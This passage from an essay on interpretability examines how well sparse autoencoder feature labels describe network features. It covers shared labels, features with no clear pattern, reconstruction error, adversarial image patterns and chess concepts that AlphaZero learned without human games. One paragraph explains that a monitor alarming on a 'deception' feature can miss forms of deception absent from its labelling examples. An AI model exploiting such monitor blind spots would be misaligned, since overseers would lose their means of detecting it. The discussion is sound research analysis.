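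Interventions can mislead too. If several parts of a network do the same job, removing one may change nothing, even though the model uses it. This is a possible reply to Freiesleben's argument about the 37 airplane units. An intervention can also change the model's answer without showing how the model normally reaches it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment in which an edit changed the answer by switching on a route that had been inactive.

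Sometimes the test is faulty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a check in which a feature pointed in the opposite direction from the concept it matched. Strengthening the feature pushed the output into a range that the network cuts off at zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found that features strongly associated with a concept often, but not always, had the expected specific effect. The exceptions might mean that some features lack the role their association suggests, or that the test missed their effects.

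A feature's effect may also depend on the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the model's next-token scores changed. In three dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, few features had a consistent effect. The effects were somewhat more orderly for features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in. They were mostly scattered for features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

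We would expect that from copying, because the output depends on the word being copied. A list of promoted words would be a bad label for such a feature, even if it were correct in every context tested. "Copies the earlier word" would be better, but a labeler might not think of it from the activating examples or the promoted words alone.

### Labels as working hypotheses

Many researchers would accept that labels leave things out and still defend them. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that a "feature description is a hypothesis about its behavior", and a hypothesis can be useful before anyone has finished testing it. They rate selected activating examples as weak evidence for a label and correct predictions on new text as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence comes from near misses and counterexamples, and from showing that the description doesn't fit similar features equally well. A claim about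 the feature's role in the model's computation needs separate evidence from controlled interventions.

This defence works well for exploration. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses features to find differences between collections of text, at one-half to one-eighth the cost of using a language model. If an analyst infers from a label that one collection mentions coffee more often, they can read the texts and see that they mention coffins. The mistake wastes a few minutes. An incomplete label may also make the analyst overlook something, but a search for leads doesn't have to find all of them.

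The defence also covers choosing candidates for steering, as long as somebody tests each one before using it. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can be useful for control even if the explanation of how it works is wrong. Smith and colleagues likewise argue that interpretability has worthwhile goals besides finding a model's true concepts.

A label is a hypothesis about a feature, and people sometimes rely on it without checking it. A monitor that raises an alarm only when a "deception" feature fires depends on the feature responding to every relevant kind of deception, including kinds missing from the examples used to label it. An auditor who explains a model's decision by listing the labels of active features assumes that those features influenced the decision. A developer who suppresses a feature because of its label may remove something the label doesn't mention. Each of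 these users needs evidence for the specific assumption they rely on. A detection score gives only partial evidence that the monitor's feature responds to every relevant kind of deception, and no evidence that the auditor's features influenced the decision.

Ronge and colleagues suggest treating features more like drugs, which regulators approve on evidence of their effects even when nobody fully understands how they work. The label would then matter less than a detailed record of what happens when people change the feature. That record would need to include something like a dose, meaning how strongly the feature was changed. When the researchers steered with a feature for tennis at strength 1, the sport the model named as its favorite changed from baseball to soccer, and it changed to tennis only at strength 2.

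## What becomes of features that share a label or have none?

A label can describe its feature correctly without distinguishing it from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision and measures it in a public set of 722 hand-labeled features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. The features have only 235 different labels. 
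Some 82.1 percent of them share a label with at least one other feature, and 101 are labeled "plural nouns".

Other features never get a usable label. It is harder to find out what happens to them because they tend to drop out before anyone reports a result.

### How far a label narrows the choice

McCann's measure, descriptive resolution, is the amount of information a label gives about which feature it belongs to. The unit is the bit, and each bit halves the number of candidates:

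$$R = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Here $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number that carry label $a$. The first term is the information needed to pick one feature out of $N$. The sum is the average information a reader still needs after reading the label.

Suppose eight features have four labels between them:

| Label | Features | Bits still missing | Contribution to the average |
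|---|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 4 | 2 | 4/8 × 2 = 1.00 |
| "chess" | 2 | 1 | 2/8 × 1 = 0.25 |
| "negation" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Picking one feature out of eight takes 3 bits. The reader still lacks 1.25 bits on average, so the resolution is 1.75 bits, or 58 percent of the maximum.

Identifying one of the 722 real features takes 9.50 bits of information, and the labels provide 6.65 bits, or 70 percent. The missing 2.85 bits are, on average, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The ambiguity varies widely by label, since 129 features have a label to themselves while 101 share the label "plural nouns".

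McCann counts two labels as the same only if the wording is identical, which understates the overlap. "Plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different, and so do "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs". But McCann also ignores the notes that accompany 70 of the features. Some of the "plural nouns" features have notes such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages", so the labelers had recorded part of the difference between these features outside the label. The percentages may also be slightly off, because the figures for the two models add up to 747 features instead of 722, and McCann mentions removing only one duplicate.

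### Features chosen for grammar

The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) mainly studied how a model chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They gave the model pairs of openings that differ only in number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimated how much each feature contributed to the change in the model's preference. A feature that responds equally to both openings gets an estimate of zero. The procedure therefore selects features that distinguish singular from plural and, as one would expect, "plural nouns" fits many of them. Another task used biographies of male professors and female nurses, which probably explains the labels about gender.

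McCann's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. The 15 most common labels all concern number or gender and cover 326 features. Removing them leaves 396 features and 220 labels. The proportion of features that share a label then falls from 82 to 67 percent, and the resolution rises from 70 to about 87 percent of the maximum. The difference probably overstates the effect of the tasks, since removing the largest groups would improve the figures for any set of labels.

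The small sample has the opposite effect. Each Pythia dictionary has 32,768 features, but the labeled set contains only 277 from all of them combined, so most of the features that might deserve the same label are missing. Therefore, neither 82 nor 67 percent is a good estimate for a whole dictionary.

McCann expects collision to be worse among machine-written labels, because language models describe features in a narrower range of phrases, but has not measured it. The image-labelling program that learned from crowd workers had a narrow vocabulary, which gives this expectation some support. However, machine-written labels are often whole sentences, which seldom match word for word, so a fair comparison would have to group labels by meaning.

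### Why detection scores miss shared labels

Suppose one feature fires on passages about chess openings, another fires on passages about endgames, and a labeler calls both "chess". In the detection test for the first feature, the judge sees some passages about openings and some random text. Chess is a rare subject, so the random text contains none, and the judge gets every answer right. The same happens with the second feature, so both labels get a perfect score, although nobody could use them to tell the features apart.

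McCann proves that if two features have the same label and fire on exactly the same test texts, any test of this kind must give them the same score. McCann admits that the proof is trivial, and it covers the less troubling case, since no description of when two such features fire could distinguish them. When the features fire on different texts, a label that is too broad scores lower on a detection test, provided the random sample includes some of the other feature's texts. It often will if that feature fires on plural nouns, but hardly ever if it fires on chess.

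McCann's proposed discrimination score puts such texts into the test deliberately:

1. For each feature, find several others that tend to fire on the same texts.
2. For each of these neighbors, pick a text on which the labeled feature fires and the neighbor does not, and another text for which the reverse is true.
3. Show both texts to a judge who has only the label, and check whether the judge rates the first as the better match.

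The judge can only guess when the label is "chess" and scores about 0.5, but should score close to 1 when the label is "chess openings". Using eight neighbors, with four pairs of texts for each neighbor, would take 32 comparisons per feature. McCann has not yet tried the method on real features.

The test's result would depend on how the neighbors are chosen. The Gemma feature for words beginning with "sta" and the one for "state" do not fire on the same words, so a search for features that fire together could miss the pair. The test should catch this pair, because the first feature's label omits the exception for "state". Searching for features with similar directions, which McCann mentions as an alternative, would be more likely to find it.

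McCann also suggests a correction that needs no new tests: dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that carry the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would drop below 0.01. But a label's score would then depend on how many similar features somebody happened to label, and a labeler could avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless word to the label.

### When a shared label is useful

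An ordinary classification is meant to group many things under one heading. Sharing a label is a fault only if the label is meant to identify a single feature, and each feature already has a number that identifies it.

Marks and colleagues studied circuits, meaning the parts of a model responsible for particular behaviors. One circuit had 86 parts, and 86 distinct labels would have made it harder to see what the circuit does. So in a summary diagram, they merged the features that did similar work. The diagram shows that the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural and where a relative clause begins, and then makes a matching verb more likely.

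They also repaired a classifier that was supposed to recognize people's professions but relied heavily on gender. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to the task and switched them off. Many of these detected gendered names or pronouns, and they didn't need to tell those features apart because they were removing all of them. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. The rate at which its answers matched the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, where chance is 50.

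When several features share the label "gender", someone who switches off one of them could wrongly assume that none are still active. McCann makes a similar point about research papers, where a claim about "the plural nouns feature" may be true of only one of many features with that label.

Shared labels are harder to judge when the features are in different layers. Of the 106 labels that McCann found more than once, 60 occur in more than one layer. McCann rightly treats the features that share these labels as clearly different. But a model passes information from layer to layer, so several of these features may carry the same information at successive stages, in which case the same label is correct for all of them. McCann concedes that some of this redundancy comes from the model rather than from faulty labels. Separating harmless sharing from harmful sharing would require comparing what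 the features do, which a count of matching labels doesn't measure.

### What "noisy" covers

Most schemes for sorting features include a category for those without a recognizable pattern. Kim and colleagues call it "noisy activation", and it contained 43 to 46 percent of the features in their dictionary after software extended the experts' judgments.

A feature can end up in the "noisy" category because it has two clear but unrelated meanings, or because it has a definite effect on the output but fires on miscellaneous inputs. Kim and colleagues suggest that both kinds may need categories of their own. A feature may also look noisy because it responds to something that people have no word for. "Noisy" resembles "incoherent" on Star's list of residual categories, because its members may have little in common.

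The experts could mark a feature "unsure", but the software later gave every such feature a definite category, so the totals don't show doubtful cases either.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a much higher estimate in *SAEVerbalizer*. They picked 200 random features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B and read the examples that activated each one most strongly. They found no coherent pattern for 155 of them (77.5 percent). Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5 percent of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

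| Study | What counts as having no usable pattern | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Researchers saw no coherent pattern in the strongest examples | 77.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Experts, or software trained on their answers, chose "noisy activation" | 43–46% |
| Paulo and Belrose | People solved fewer than 30% of the intruder puzzles | about 14% |
| Paulo, Mallen and colleagues | The feature never fired on the chosen text, so it has no examples | 15% or 1%, depending on the text |

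These studies used different models and counted different things, so averaging their figures would be meaningless. The figure from Meng and colleagues is the most surprising, because the strongest examples are usually the easiest to interpret. With 200 features, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 72 to 83 percent. The researchers' standard of coherence could affect the figure more, and they do not report how many people read the examples or whether the readers agreed. Their dictionary is also 16 times the size of Kim and colleagues', so it may contain more obscure features.

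### Filtering before the count

Meng and colleagues inspected these features because they needed training data for a labeler that works without activating examples. They insert a feature's direction into a language model's activations and train the model to write the label. To avoid teaching it bad labels, they had another language model check Neuronpedia's labels in two rounds. They kept a feature for training only if this second model rated both the consistency of the examples and the precision of the label at least 4 out of 5, and if the label fitted at least seven of eight examples.

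The judge's instructions warn against labels such as "words with subsequent context" and "sentence endings", and against lists of unrelated words. Vague labels like these probably hide leftover features among the ordinary entries in a directory.

Judging by the sizes of the training and test sets, only 5 to 10 percent of features qualified in the layer the researchers had inspected by hand, which roughly matches their own count. In an earlier layer, at least 19 percent qualified.

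Filtering bad labels out of the training data makes sense, but it also removes every feature for which the right answer is "no clear pattern". The trained labeler will presumably give such features a confident label too. Features that track tone or subject matter over a whole paragraph would also have more trouble passing the filter, because the judge must look for a property of the most strongly activating token and disregard the passage's general topic.

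The test features had passed the same filter or a stricter one. In its best layer, the new labeler agreed with Neuronpedia on 52.3 percent of features that met the ordinary standard. It agreed on 80.5 percent of a set that met the strictest standard and came from the low-numbered end of the dictionary, where clear features are more common. Meng and colleagues disclose all this, but a reader who saw only the 80.5 percent would greatly overestimate how well the method works on a random feature.

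The hand inspection shows how filtering changes a result. Among the features with a clear pattern, 23 of 45 labels were accurate, or 51 percent. If we also count the features without a clear pattern, as we must to describe the whole dictionary, the figure is 11.5 percent.

Choosing features for their role in a task has a similar effect. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety to rate how interpretable features were, from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8, those that mattered most for verb agreement averaged 62.3, and those that mattered most to the profession classifier averaged 81.5. Papers about circuits mostly display features chosen this way, so their readers see clearer features than they would in a random sample from the dictionary.

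Such papers also leave out many features to keep the labelling manageable. Marks and colleagues set a high threshold for the circuit with 86 parts, and those parts accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task. They also published thousands of other, unlabelled circuits that a program had found.

Filtering by score does not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues sorted features by score alone, using fixed thresholds, 58 percent of the features labeled noisy in their reference answers came out as "well explained". A claim that most features are interpretable can therefore be too optimistic, either by leaving out features that nobody could describe or by counting some of them as successes.

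The harm depends on whether the leftover features do anything important, and the evidence on that is mixed. The ratings are somewhat reassuring, since they suggest that features with a large effect on a task are clearer than average. But people chose tasks for which they already had the vocabulary. The low-numbered features in the Gemma 3 dictionary also suggest that the leftovers matter less. The training method requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, so those features tend to contribute more to the reconstruction. Many unclear features may therefore be small corrections. None of these studies removed all the unclear features together to measure how much worse the model would perform.

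### What the autoencoder does not reconstruct

An SAE reconstructs each activation only approximately, so part of a network's activity never becomes a feature. Researchers sometimes call this remainder "dark matter". It has no feature number or directory page to attach a label to.

In the Pythia dictionaries of Marks and colleagues, the remainder accounts for 1 to 15 percent of the variation in the activations. Their circuit diagrams show it as triangles among the labeled boxes. When they removed the remainders from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, the model's performance on verb agreement dropped severely. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that removing the remainders from a circuit in Gemma 2 2B destroyed performance completely. The remainder may therefore contain information that the task needs.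 But small inaccuracies in several layers could also add up to a large one, so we can't tell from the damage how much of this information the remainder contains.

To find out what the remainder consists of, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of it they could predict with a weighted sum of the original activation's numbers. This predictable, or linear, part varied between 15 and 72 percent across dictionaries and was often about half. It shrinks as dictionaries grow, so it probably includes features that a larger dictionary would learn. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features did not change. Larger SAEs also reconstructed poorly mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

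Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part, in a case where the two parts were about equally large. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and the labels of the nonlinear SAE's features scored about five percentage points lower. These gaps are modest, so the nonlinear part can be described at least partly. Restoring either part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so neither is mere noise.

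The text used to train an SAE also affects what ends up in the remainder. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller remainder, and less of it was linear. The general-purpose SAEs had apparently left out clinical patterns they could have represented, because they used their features for other subjects.

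A larger or more specialized dictionary can recover some of what a general one leaves out. Engels and colleagues tried a more powerful method of choosing which features to activate, which reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed its nonlinear part. An auditor who read every label in such a dictionary would learn nothing about that part of the model's activity.

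## Do networks have features that match no human concept?

A feature may lack a usable label for at least four reasons:

1. The feature is noise, and the inputs that activate it have nothing in common.
2. The extraction method cut it badly, so it covers part of one pattern or parts of several.
3. The labeler lacks the expertise to recognize the pattern, as most people would if they had to read protein sequences.
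4. People have no concept for the pattern.

A machine concept is a pattern that a network uses but people have no concept for. No labeler could have found the right word for it, because there isn't one. Under the other explanations, human vocabulary needs no additions, and the remedy is to discard the feature, extract it again or find a better-informed labeler.

### Telling the reasons apart

Someone who reads only the activating examples can't tell these cases apart, because the examples look like a jumble in all of them. The intruder puzzle from Paulo and Belrose can reveal patterns that people can see but not name, though people would fail it whether the examples were noise or shared a pattern people can't perceive. Researchers need a non-human learner to distinguish those two cases.

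| Reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Noise | A second network, trained on examples, cannot learn to predict where the feature fires, and removing the feature changes little |
| Bad cut | A clear pattern appears when researchers combine the feature with its neighbors or train another dictionary |
| Missing expertise | A specialist, or a specialist database, recognizes the pattern |
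| No human concept | A second network can learn the pattern and the model uses it, but specialists do not recognize it |

The evidence in the bottom row depends partly on nobody having recognized the pattern so far, and a specialist might still recognize it. The evidence would be more convincing if experts who did not know the pattern learned to use it from examples. One study has tried this with chess players.

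### Image patterns that people overlook

The best-known evidence for machine concepts comes from image classifiers. Someone with access to a classifier can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no real difference, yet the classifier labels it a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these altered images, which many researchers treated as malfunctions, work by changing patterns that do help to tell dogs from cats.

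Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any measurable property of an image, so "pattern" is a clearer word here. Let $y$ be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and let $f(x)$ measure how strongly image $x$ shows a pattern. The pattern is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change $\delta$ to every image:

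$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

Suppose furriness and a faint texture both measure 1 in every dog photograph and −1 in every cat photograph. An imperceptible change to a dog photograph can lower furriness to 0.9 at most, but it can lower texture to −1, the value for a cat. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so it doesn't reward a classifier for using furriness rather than texture.

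To test whether such patterns are predictive, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training photographs in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until a classifier assigned each one to a wrong class. They then relabeled each photograph with that wrong class, so a person might see a dog labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones.

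| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered pictures, each with a randomly chosen label | 63.3% |
| Altered pictures, with every class given the same wrong label throughout | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10 percent. The bottom row is the most striking because the visible content there consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier that had learned from what people can see would have done worse than chance, so this one must have learned from the alterations.

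Other networks learn these patterns too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabeled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by adversarial images made for the original classifier. They conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as models rely on such patterns.

### What the overlooked patterns might be

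Some adversarial examples are quirks of a single network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result with relabeled pictures, then checked whether an alteration that fooled one classifier also changed the outputs of four copies trained from different random starting points. They compared ordinary adversarial pictures with ones designed to fool only the original classifier. After random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes, 95 percent of the ordinary ones still fooled the classifier, while 86 percent of those designed for one network went back to their correct class. A similar check could help distinguish features that are machine concepts from those that are noise.

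A predictive pattern may still be too narrow to count as a concept. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one set of pictures that kept only robust patterns and another that kept only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in several ways and compared the results with training on natural images. On one image collection, networks trained to classify reached 88 percent of the natural-image accuracy with robust patterns and 65 percent with non-robust ones. For networks trained to remove noise, the figures were 86 and 14 percent. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust patterns as shortcuts for a particular kind of training.

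That is a good reason to doubt that these patterns describe the world in general. It matters less for labels, because a label is supposed to describe what a particular network responds to, and the classifiers do use the shortcuts. Many human concepts, such as "offside" in a few sports, also serve only one purpose.

The patterns might also be combinations of features that people could label individually. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that when a network's features overlap, an attacker can activate one by slightly changing many others. If 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, "cat" rises by $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. The combined change looks like noise to a person because the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "cat".

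In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap between features (superposition) generally made a network easier to attack, and that training it to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. SAEs reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions better, which suggests that these versions had less superposition. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that some non-robust patterns are entangled with meaningful ones and others are artifacts of the dataset.

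People may also perceive these patterns to some extent. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed nearly 1,200 participants pairs of almost identical pictures with no time limit. One picture in each pair had been altered to make networks more likely to see, for example, a cat, and participants chose the picture that looked more catlike to them. Their choices leaned the same way as the networks' by about 3 to 7 percentage points.

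Earlier studies disagreed about this. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people could anticipate how machines would label a wide range of adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses based on superficial cues such as color, and found that the agreement fell to near chance with tighter controls. Those studies included pictures that were much more obviously strange, so they don't contradict the later result. But a slight preference for one of two pictures is much less than having a concept that a person could recognize in a new photograph or put into words.

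*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these patterns in their own categories if they could recognize them. They probably would if a pattern in an X-ray predicted disease in every hospital, but not if it came from one hospital's scanner. The image experiments show that networks use predictive patterns that people overlook. They don't show how many concepts those patterns contain, and none of the experiments matches a pattern to an individual SAE feature.

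### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that it uses and people do not. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations, but found the directions without an SAE:

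1. They compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They then found the sparsest direction on which the positions in the chosen line scored higher, or lower if the plan was to avoid something.
2. They tested whether the concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the relevant positions. The earlier version trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.
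3. They tested whether the direction was easier to rebuild from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on grandmasters' games. This eliminated 27.1 percent of the rest.

About 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. Passing the teaching test is good evidence that a candidate isn't noise, because the student network improved on positions it had not seen, and improved more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The novelty test is weaker because it shows only that an idea is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely use might pass.

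Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
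| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters' results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. With only about four puzzles per concept before and after, one or two easier puzzles could explain an apparent improvement. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, although the researchers think this is less likely with such experienced players.

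The student network had a control condition with random positions, but the grandmasters did not. Without one, we can't tell whether the grandmasters improved because of the specific concepts or would have improved just as much by studying random AlphaZero solutions.

One of the concepts shows how hard they are to label. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, but admit that it isn't clear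 exactly what the examples have in common.

A labeler with only that description would struggle to say which new positions belong, because the description could fit a lot of strong chess. The grandmaster who studied examples of this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, so the examples may have conveyed something the description does not. The individual ideas were familiar to the grandmaster but their combination was surprising, so the concept may be a new arrangement of old ideas, which could also be true of many unlabeled features.

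### Protein features and missing database entries

Biology allows a more systematic check for missing expertise, because databases record much of what specialists know. Elana Simon and James Zou, in *InterPLM* (2024), trained SAEs on ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences, and compared the features with annotations in the protein database Swiss-Prot. Many features matched known binding sites and structural motifs. Others fired on coherent patterns that matched no annotation.

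One feature matched the Nudix box, a short sequence motif typical of a family of enzymes. It also fired on a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry did not mention the motif, and a second database, InterPro, confirmed that the motif was there. Biologists already had the concept, but the Swiss-Prot entry was incomplete. If Swiss-Prot had been the only reference, the firing would have looked like either a mistake or a discovery.

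A feature that matches nothing in any database is a better candidate for a machine concept, but the databases may lack it only because nobody has studied the proteins it fires on. To confirm a new concept, biologists would need an experiment, such as changing the part of a protein where the feature fires and measuring which functions the protein loses.

### Concepts that people could never learn

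The chess concepts were new to the grandmasters but apparently learnable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish such concepts from what they call alien concepts. Some concepts that a machine can use but people don't yet understand could become understandable with effort, a good explanation or an effective translation. Alien concepts are the ones people could never understand, whatever anyone did.

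Interpretability research depends on the assumption that few alien concepts matter to a model's behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behavior of an intelligence within some class of complexity, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. They offer no arguments for the conjecture and leave the class of complexity undefined, so it is a proposal for further research.

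The chess study can't show whether alien concepts exist, because it searched only for concepts that a student could learn. Some of the 97.6 percent that failed the teaching filter may have been noise or tied to a single position, but any alien concepts would probably have failed it too. The grandmasters' failure to improve on five concepts is also weak evidence that those concepts can't be learned, since a few more examples or a better teacher might have helped.

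The usual criteria for representation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, raise a further difficulty. They resemble Freiesleben's two conditions but add a third, that an intervention must be able to make the model wrongly treat an input as having the property. To apply any of the three, a researcher must say which inputs have the property. Nobody could do this for an alien concept, and the only available standard might be another network.

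For labeling, whether a concept is unfamiliar or alien may matter less than how hard it is to learn. Under the strong conjecture, which allows people unlimited time, memory aids and other tools, a concept that takes an expert ten years to learn would count as understandable. But no short label would convey it to someone browsing a directory.

### The case for convergence

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, gives a reason to expect few machine concepts. It holds that the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful to very different learners, so they will arrive at roughly the same concepts. For example, almost any learner trying to predict how a gas will behave would do better to track its temperature than the position of every molecule. If the hypothesis is right, most unlabeled features should be noise, bad cuts, or patterns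 that a specialist could name.

AlphaZero is good evidence for some convergence between network and human concepts, because it couldn't have copied those concepts from human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations. They become predictable around the time in training when its knowledge of openings develops rapidly. Language models are weaker evidence, since they could have absorbed human categories from the human-written text they learn from.

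Comparisons of whole networks also show some convergence. Minyoung Huh and colleagues, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), found that better language models arranged captions more like the way vision models arranged the matching pictures. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

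Different networks can converge on the same features without converging on the ones people use. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, classifiers with different designs picked up the same patterns, which people overlook. This result fits the hypothesis's claim that learners find what is in the data, but it counts against the claim that they will find what people find.

A search for human concepts also can't reveal how much of a network they account for. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones, which they say "drift toward alien representations". The drop shows that human concepts become harder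 to read in the deeper layers, but not what replaces them. Those layers might contain machine concepts, or they might have discarded information about the board that the network no longer needed to choose a move.

The evidence for convergence and the evidence for machine concepts are compatible, since networks share many concepts with people, at least in chess, and also use regularities that people miss. Nobody has measured how many of a network's concepts fall into each group, because one kind of study looks for concepts people already have and the other looks for concepts that pass a filter for novelty.

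### Familiar labels for unfamiliar computations

Even a feature with a good label may not be a concept the network uses. Some critics of SAEs argue that features can reflect structure in the data without being what the network computes with.

A hypothetical network draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into settings for a few dozen quantities, such as body size, neck length and furriness, and its later layers use only these settings to draw the shape. If researchers train an SAE on the later layers, they may get features that fire on "camel", "otter" and "horse", because those combinations of settings keep recurring. The later layers have no separate variable for camels, even though the labels would predict the activations well and strengthening the camel feature might produce a camel. Given the right settings, these layers would draw an animal that has never existed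 just as readily.

A label such as "camel" would then correctly describe when the feature fires but mislead readers about how the network draws. Size, furriness and the other quantities are active for every animal, so the sparsity penalty encourages this result, just as it favors a single feature for "blue square". The features that Heap and colleagues labeled in untrained networks are a real example of features that reflect the data, since those networks had not learned anything.

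The argument is weaker for a language model than for a network with a single task. A language model handles Latin grammar, computer code and recipes, but rarely all at once, so quantities that are always active within one task are rarely active across all its text. A dictionary of limited size also doesn't have room for a separate feature for every combination in every task, so it may do better to learn the underlying quantities and reuse them.

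Researchers could test whether a network computes with categories like "camel" and "otter" or with underlying quantities like size, neck length and furriness by setting those quantities to a combination that never occurs in the data. A network that uses the quantities should draw a coherent new animal, while one that uses the categories should produce a muddle or a familiar animal. Counting unlabeled features can't replace this test, because a machine concept may be spread across several features that all have sensible human labels.

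## Would new words or free text avoid borrowed categories?

When readers see a label such as "camel", they apply everything they associate with camels. One way to avoid this is to coin a new word without those associations. Another is to have a language model describe a network's activations in a few hundred words of ordinary prose instead of a short label.

### The case for new words

In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model whose activation tracked reasonably well whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion. People came to call it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such a name encourages confirmation bias, because researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks and a familiar word makes it easy to assume they have found one. Hewitt and colleagues would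 write $\text{sentiment}_M$, with M for machine, as a reminder that the network's concept probably differs from the human one in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out.

The worry is reasonable, since the word "missing" misled one of the DECODE experts. But Hewitt and colleagues do not test whether a marked name like $\text{sentiment}_M$ makes people more careful, and that name still contains the word "sentiment". A feature's number would be a more neutral name, but a reader couldn't tell from "feature 2,011" what the feature represents.

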